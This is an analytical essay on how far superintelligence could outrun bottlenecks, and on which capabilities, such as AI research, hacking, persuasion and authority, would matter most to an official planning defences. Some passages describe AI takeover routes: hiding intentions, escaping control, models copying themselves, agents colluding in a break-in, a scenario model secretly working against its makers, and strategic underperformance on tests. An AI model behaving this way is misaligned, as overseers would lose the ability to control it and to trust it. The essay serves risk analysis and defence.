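- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
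- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict the movements of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many technologies that work. Amodei's examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation requires a minimum of energy.

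He thinks only physical laws are absolute limits. Given time, a system could design a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals, or a better way to run clinical trials. So he expects obstacles to hold intelligence back a great deal at first, but expects it to find more and more ways around them.

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than luck or waiting. He also points to CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.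 Amodei thinks better minds could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Successful scientists also get more money, better students and larger laboratories, which might explain some of their later discoveries. CRISPR looks overdue only in hindsight, because biologists in the 1980s knew of many other oddities in bacteria and could not tell which would be useful. Amodei himself calls his forecasts guesses.

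### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much difference the slow steps make:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/s + f),

where f is the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. For Narayanan's software engineer, whose coding takes no time at all, f is 2/3 and s is unlimited, which gives his figure of 1.5.

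| Share that nobody can shorten (f) | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a project, thinking 100 times faster makes the whole project about 4.8 times faster, and no increase in thinking speed could make it more than 5 times faster. If waiting takes up only 5%, the same increase in thinking speed makes the project about 17 times faster.

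Amodei's forecast amounts to a speed-up of about ten. If AI did the rest of the work 100 times faster, the share of time spent on unavoidable delay (f) would have to be about 9%. Biology probably involves more waiting than that today, so his forecast seems to require AI to remove some of the waiting or run many projects at once. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. Under the formula, that would require no unavoidable delay at all if AI thought 100 times faster.

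The formula applies to the time one project takes, but a field can run many projects at once. A thousand one-year experiments can finish within the same year if there are enough laboratories and none depends on the results of another. Amodei believes many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent in this way. If he is right, biology as a whole could speed up by more than any single project does, as long as there are enough laboratories.

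### Fewer experiments

The formula also treats f as fixed, although a better thinker may need fewer experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight for thinking and two for experiments. With thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 2.08 years. Making the thinking ten times faster again saves less than a month. But with thinking 100 times faster, needing half as many experiments would cut the total to 1.08 years, and needing a tenth as many would cut it to 0.28 years, or about three and a half months.

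Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence matters here. Faster thinking increases s, which soon stops helping. A country of fast experts who design experiments only as well as today's best scientists do would still have to wait for most of the same results. Better thinking can reduce f, which may help a great deal.

Clinical trials show how f might fall. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the benefit. If a trial of an ordinary drug needs 5,000 patients, a drug with five times the effect would need about 200. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, took about nine months to reach approval, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

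However, doctors running a trial also have to look for side effects, which don't become easier to find when the drug works better. To be reasonably sure that a serious side effect occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, they have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. If it takes five years to appear, they have to wait five years, unless somebody finds an earlier sign of it.

A superintelligence might well need far fewer experiments than people do, but it is hard to see how it could need none. Some people who expect a great deal from superintelligence argue that experiments are mostly a convenience, because a large enough computer could in principle work out what a drug will do from the basic laws of physics, which fit on a postcard. But those laws don't include the starting conditions. Nobody could derive a dog from them without first knowing what a dog is, and a simulation of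 a patient would need far more detail about the patient than any doctor can measure.

Amodei expects self-improving AI to make less difference than many people imagine, because obstacles other than intelligence would limit what it could do. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* disagreed, because AI could put many times more thought into getting round those obstacles than our whole civilisation has put into any topic. This is a reasonable argument against a firm limit, but we can't estimate from it how much time the extra thought would save, because that depends on what causes the delays.

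### Games, forecasting and mathematics

Games provide the clearest evidence that performance can rise well above the human level. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The following year AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, and their play was still far from the limit of what was possible. Chess programs also kept improving long after they had overtaken the world champion.

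Chess programs may be approaching the ceiling, however. The best ones draw nearly all their games against one another from the normal starting position, so organisers give them unbalanced openings to produce some wins. A perfect player starting from the normal position would probably score only slightly more than half against Stockfish. Stockfish already beats people about as often as a perfect player would.

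Go also shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still have a serious weakness. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. So a program's rating, which is based on games against ordinary opponents, may greatly overstate how well it does against someone who has studied its faults.

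Forecasting probably has a lower ceiling. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone can find out. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 60% averages 0.22. The ten-point error adds only 0.01 because most of the score comes from chance that no forecaster can remove.

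In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal public tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. This shows that AI can compete with very good human forecasters. But one season has a limited number of questions, so luck matters, and beating individual entrants is easier than beating a trained team or the combined forecast of a crowd. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained teams could therefore still be right. It would be wrong if AI found information that people overlook and could justifiably assign a 95% probability to events that the best teams put at 70%.

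Mathematics has no known ceiling of this kind, since some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read in a lifetime. AI has recently improved very fast at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI declared a corrected version of the tier saturated, after AI had solved the last remaining problem. The tier can therefore no longer measure further improvement.

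The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in 2026 avoid that problem where somebody can verify them. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The others depend on human review, and OpenAI has warned that they could contain errors. Even for a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and the computer can't judge whether the result is important.

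### Where nobody can check the answer cheaply

When answers are easy to check, a system benefits in two ways. It can practise on a huge scale, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games against itself in a few days. It can also make many attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt to prove a theorem has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the proof checker Lean can identify. Without a checker, the system would have no reliable way to choose among the 500 candidates.

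In medicine, checking a treatment can take years and hundreds of patients. Doctors also never see what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. In politics, a government can't run the same election or peace negotiation twice, and its opponents will change their behaviour once they see its plan. A system could make 500 plans for ending a war as easily as 500 proofs, but somebody would still have to choose one without knowing whether it would work.

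Some parts of biology are much easier to check. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins, and Amodei considers it evidence that AI can solve problems that remained too complex for people after decades of careful modelling. It could learn because experimenters had already worked out the shapes of many thousands of proteins, at great expense. AI may therefore advance fastest on medical problems for which people have already collected the answers, or for which it can invent a quick and reliable test. Skills learned in mathematics may also carry over to problems nobody can check, but good results in mathematics don't show that they do.

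The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence generally matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts describes their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence at running a company or a country. The Swedish figures are weak support for this, because voters and boards may choose leaders for charm or determination. The figures also cover only people, so they can't show how much a far better mind would gain. AI Impacts thinks extra intelligence probably brings smaller gains in unpredictable situations, but doubts that the gains fall to nearly zero.

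Amodei's limits also apply unequally to attack and defence. He counts laws and clinical trials as constraints because a well-behaved AI would respect them, but a criminal, or an AI that had escaped control, would not. People developing a vaccine need trials and factories, while someone can release a pathogen without approval. Defenders may therefore have a larger share of work that AI cannot speed up, and equally good AI would not make both sides equally fast. The official can reduce that share by having regulators agree trial designs and paying factories to keep spare capacity before an attack.

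## Which capabilities would matter

Because headroom varies from task to task, the official needs to know which tasks would give a system power over people. A program can be vastly better than anyone at Go without gaining any. Bostrom picked out six capabilities that he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, and called them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on that chapter of his book, lists them with their uses:

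- Intelligence amplification is skill at improving AI, including the system itself.
- Strategising is skill at reaching distant goals against opposition.
- Social manipulation would win the system support, and could talk people into releasing it from their control.
- Hacking would let it steal money and computers, or escape.
- Technology research could give it weapons and surveillance.
- Economic productivity would earn the money to pay for everything else.

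By Bostrom's definition, a system has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world in that field. A program that hacks better than any person does not qualify if the world's security teams, using their own software, can still keep it out. Researchers have mostly tested whether AI can outperform individual people, which is a much easier standard to meet.

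### How one capability could supply the others

Bostrom expected AI systems to have uneven skills only at first. A system that was excellent at AI research and hopeless with people could build itself social skills. In the takeover he describes, the system takes charge of its own improvement and acquires whichever superpowers it lacks. It then hides its intentions until it is ready to act openly.

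One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a brilliant manipulator could get human researchers to improve it. A system with only ordinary social skills could probably do the same if it earned or stole enough money. If nearly any of the six capabilities can lead to the rest, guarding against only one would achieve little.

But every route depends on something that people control. Another commenter imagined a trading program that gathered a large share of the world's wealth. Someone replied that people would sooner close the stock markets and require shares to be bought in person, on paper, than tolerate that. This is probably too optimistic, since governments would have to notice in time and closing the markets would be enormously expensive. Still, money is useful only while other people accept it, and the owner of a stolen computer can switch it off.

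The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people their spectacular power over the physical world. Davis pointed out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

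One explanation of why humans were different, from a comment under the notes, is that they became powerful by getting better at storing and passing on knowledge, which need not depend on general intelligence. If so, an AI's ability to share what it learns could matter more than how clever each copy is. The number of agents and their coordination can also matter, as well as individual skill. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

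### Automated AI research

Some of the book's readers thought intelligence amplification much more important than the other five capabilities because it is the most direct way to gain the others. The evidence about it changed a good deal during 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares, so the figures need independent checking.

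A company can hand a quarter of its work to AI without getting much faster. Anthropic has said that it will take stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. In September it still found no sustained twofold acceleration.

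METR reached a different conclusion in November, after 11 weeks of looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without that use of AI.

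Anthropic and METR disagree partly because they counted different models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

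The figure of 1.9 is too uncertain for a planner to rely on heavily. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index covers tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80%.

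In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the other 45%. Code review is one example of work that has not kept up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

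*Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. A laboratory where agents monitor the experiments but people still start most of them is some way from full automation.

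If automated AI research is decisive, the official should protect the AI laboratories first. She would need to guard them against thieves and against the models working inside them, which could alter their successors or copy themselves elsewhere. Patching hospital software would come later, since a system that had used its research skill to acquire the other superpowers would probably get past the patches.

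### Working alone for a long time

A different answer is that persistence matters more than brilliance. An agent that loses track of its aim after an hour cannot run a company or a military campaign, however good its ideas are. An agent with a 95% chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake would complete a 40-hour job only about 13% of the time. Raising the hourly figure to 99% would increase its chance of finishing to about 67%, although the improvement would be hard to notice by watching it for a single hour.

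The usual measure of this is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

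The last of these estimates had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to measure its limit, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, which METR considered close to the most it could measure. A model with a 16-hour horizon can still fail often. If failures came at a constant rate, it would have an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 5 hours, and a 99% chance only for tasks of about 14 minutes.

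METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

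Equal proportional increases on METR's time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rate at which AI was improving could have changed even if METR's chart showed a straight line.

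Results from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data like these that forecasts based on time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in messy, real research. He is probably right about what AI can do now. But OpenAI's figures for March were 23% and 13%, so its agents were improving quickly even on real tasks. A planner who assumes they will remain unreliable is taking a considerable risk.

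If long autonomous work matters most, the official should protect targets that used to be too small to interest a skilled attacker. Few expert criminals would spend three weeks on a rural clinic or a village water company. Someone with a thousand persistent agents could attack all such targets at once, and they often have no security staff. She could also require companies to keep records of what long-running agents do, so that investigators can find where one went wrong.

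### Hacking and persuasion

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over completely. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. The model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No defenders were watching the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that AI can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but not that it could do the same to a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

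An attacker needs only one success, and five independent attempts with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance of at least one takeover. That assumes nobody notices the failed attempts, so the official should pay for hospitals to monitor their networks as well as fix their software. If hacking is the easiest route to money and computers, this would be the best use of her one large programme.

Researchers have measured persuasion more thoroughly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them, who included four world champions,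 had paid time to prepare. The table gives the average change compared with a control group that had a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

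In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks more like speed than quality.

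The AI's effect on opinions also faded. In the first three experiments, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. In the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months. Frequent conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that. The participants were strangers who had agreed to a survey, and slightly changing their opinions or getting them to donate a few pence is very different from persuading a guard to release a dangerous system. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI still has to reach its audience, and that platforms can check who is using them.

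If social manipulation matters most, the official might fund ways for the public to know who is addressing them. The evidence for this is weak, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not yet made them less persuasive in experiments. She would probably do better to make it harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts. She could also require a second person to confirm important requests through a separate channel before approving them, so that manipulating one person would not be enough.

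### Hands, money and factories

A system in a data centre can't manufacture anything by itself, so on this view its technology research can go only as fast as people or robots can carry out its designs. One reader of Bostrom's chapter would worry more about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate than about the trading program, because the shipping AI would know how to deal with the physical world.

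In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to internet access alone or internet access plus leading language models, and asked them to attempt tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

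These percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The effect seems much larger on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hands-on work may therefore be an obstacle, at least for beginners. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and it is weak evidence of how much AI helps a trained biologist.

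An AI that could run a business for itself might use the money to hire experienced workers, who might never learn who their employer was. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times when he wrote in 2026. This growth shows that customers value what AI does, but the companies receive the money, and the figures don't show whether an AI could run a business for itself.

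An official who thought physical work was the main constraint would concentrate on businesses that turn digital instructions into objects. Besides making DNA suppliers screen their orders, she could require laboratories and factories that accept online orders from strangers to verify their customers and report suspicious requests. This protection would weaken as robots improved, since an AI with its own equipment would not need to order from anyone.

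### Access and authority

Narayanan and Kapoor would look first at what people allow a system to do. A mediocre program can flood a town if it controls a dam, but a brilliant one that can only answer questions would need someone's help to do the same. Similarly, an agent with permission to make payments can move money without hacking a bank.

A company can also give a system more authority without making it more capable. If human review is the slowest part of software development, letting AI approve its own code can save a lot of time. Each such decision may look sensible, particularly if the AI has made few mistakes so far. After enough of these decisions, nobody in the company may be able to stop a bad change before it takes effect.

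However, hacking and persuasion can get a system access that nobody meant to grant. The results from the simulated network and the persuasion experiments are therefore evidence against treating a system's permissions as a fixed limit. Permissions would restrain a system that could not get around them, so they are most useful while AI is moderately capable and much less reassuring for a superintelligence.

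If authority matters most, the official should first list the actions that could do serious damage and the people or programs that can approve them. She would then protect the passwords, keys and approval systems behind those actions before paying for broader repairs to hospital software. Making the list takes little work, and she may find that some programs already have more authority than anyone intended.

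### What would settle the dispute

Whether AI research is decisive depends on whether its gains compound. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times faster, but each new generation takes 1.2 times as much research to produce as the last. If one generation takes 12 months, the next will take 9.6 and the one after that about 7.7. If the two numbers were reversed, the next two generations would take 15 months and nearly 19 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first.

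A single measurement of a twofold speed-up can't distinguish between these cases, because it doesn't show how much harder the next improvement will be. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

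It would help to measure progress again once AI leads half of Anthropic's research instead of a quarter. If the gains compound, progress should by then be well over twice the old rate, without a matching increase in computing power or staff. If it is still about twice the old rate, Naam's case becomes stronger. To check this, outsiders would need figures that companies are not currently required to publish. OpenAI itself wants the law to require AI laboratories to report indicators of recursive self-improvement, and the official could include that requirement in her plan whichever answer she favours.

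A larger biology trial with current models would help settle how far hands-on work limits AI. Reliably detecting an increase in success from 6% to 12% would take around 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. For autonomy, the most useful evidence would be company records of how often agents finished long jobs in ordinary work, with abandoned jobs included.

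Strategic skill is much harder to measure. Suppose an AI's advice raised a government's chance of success in a negotiation from 50% to 60%, which would be extremely valuable. To detect that reliably, researchers would need about 390 negotiations with the advice and 390 comparable ones without it, more than any foreign ministry has. Researchers can repeat a war game hundreds of times, but its rules leave out most of the moves that make real politics a rich domain.

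METR's judgment tasks are a start, but designing an evaluation is quite different from outmanoeuvring an opponent. A capable strategist might also have reasons to do badly on a test, so poor results would be weak evidence that a system lacked the skill. The official would have to consider what the system could do with its existing permissions if its plans were much better than they appeared.

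## Whether detailed scenarios improve plans

Even if planners can't measure how good a system's strategy is, they can write down, month by month, what a good strategy might look like. The result is a scenario, a dated, causally connected account of one way the future could go. The best-known scenario about superintelligence is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that many people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out what one would look like.

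### How the writers built AI 2027

They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies in a developing crisis.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its AI models. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the model Agent-2 in under two hours. By March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, but OpenBrain's research goes only about four times faster, partly because coding is not the only bottleneck. In the autumn, staff find inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. Because the signs are inconclusive and China is two months behind, a committee of executives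 and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In 2030, AI kills nearly everyone. In a second ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control.

Bostrom's definition might help the official judge whether OpenBrain had built a superintelligence. The scenario also helps her work out who would know about it and what evidence they would have. OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but counts only external release as deployment, so in May 2027 the institute still doesn't know about the newest ones. If the official had drafted her licence to apply when a company releases a model, she would see that OpenBrain could use Agent-4 for months without one. She could have spent a long time improving her definition without noticing this.

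Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, and the writers accept this. Lifland recalled giving the specific goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. He also pointed out that a writer can't just choose the most likely event for each month. Suppose a major shock has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In each month, the most likely outcome is no shock, but the chance of at least one in two years is about 52%. A two-year scenario with a shock is therefore slightly more typical of the future than one without, even though the writer will almost certainly get the date wrong.

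### Where the detail runs out

The writers were more confident about 2025 and 2026, for which they mostly extended existing trends, than about anything later. They warned that they were guessing at Agent-4's strategy once it was better than the best humans in most fields, and compared this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They guessed anyway because a story that stopped at "the system finds a way to win" would have lost much of its value.

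The rest of the story is specific about events but contains little superhuman thinking. OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, gains influence through office politics and lobbying. In a note on persuasion, the AI Futures Project explains that its writers weren't sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so they left that out. It also says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Limiting Agent-5 in this way makes the story easier to believe, but readers learn mainly how a fast and well-placed lobbyist might gain power. The story probably illustrates the problem a science fiction editor raised when he told Vinge that nobody could write about a boosted human.

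The numbers also become much less certain. The estimate of how fast a robot economy could grow starts from a car factory, which produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. It then considers plants and insects, some of which can double in weeks, and an artificial alga that doubles twice a day, about 730 times faster than doubling once a year. The scenario uses a rate near the slow end and compares this estimate to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory could produce its own weight in cars.

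### Grading the run-up

AI 2027 includes dates and numbers, so its writers can check it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. That figure covers only the predictions they graded numerically. The table gives three of these and, in the last row, one they commented on separately.

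| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was more like 0 to 2 months |

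They got 65% by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%. Progress on one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which version of their forecast they used. The versions differ because the graph they originally published contained an error.

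In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate to between 70 and 90%, and used 75% to project future dates. AI may not have caught up as much as this suggests, because the group also dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation, including the one for the coding test, which had been among the least accurate. It also acknowledged other mistakes. The Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI companies, the survey the group used showed no rise in public concern about AI, and AI companies' security was probably worse than in the story.

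A forecaster can turn a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time span by that pace. The scenario puts superintelligence 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take about 49 months, which gives mid-2029. At 75% the date is autumn 2028, and at 90% it is spring 2028. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down. When they allowed for this in February, their date moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

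All these dates assume that the second half of the story is right apart from its speed. The graded predictions cover revenue, computing power, test scores and similar measures from the period before any system in the story outperforms people at research. A forecaster could get them all right and still be wrong about whether automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, what such a system would want, or whether anybody could stop it. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* similarly complained that nobody can grade the claims about whether models have the aims their makers intended until something goes badly wrong. Other dated forecasts have the same problem. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a widely read 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, marks its predictions of an intelligence explosion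 and superintelligence as "Pending".

Kokotajlo was encouraged that three other methods gave roughly the same date for fully automated coding as the stretched scenario did. But he and a few colleagues chose the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be. The group concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

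### Why a good story seems likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would also suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together cannot be likelier than a suspension, because every future that contains both events contains a suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47% for the two events together and only 0.14% for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means.)

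No individual forecaster gave inconsistent answers, because each saw only one of the questions. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. If so, the first group's error was to overlook a possible cause, which the second group learned about from the longer version. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

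Imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when it is already familiar. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he had a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning. Everyone already knew that both men were running, so imagining a win gave the students no new information. In another experiment, described in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took more seriously a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

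A long scenario can mislead in this way at every step. Suppose it requires ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Even if each step has a 90% chance, the whole story has only a 35% chance. A reader who finds every step plausible may easily come away thinking that the whole story is probable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warned that futurists might write detailed histories of the future on this basis, and that people might accept large bundles of unsupported claims because a few at the centre sounded strong.

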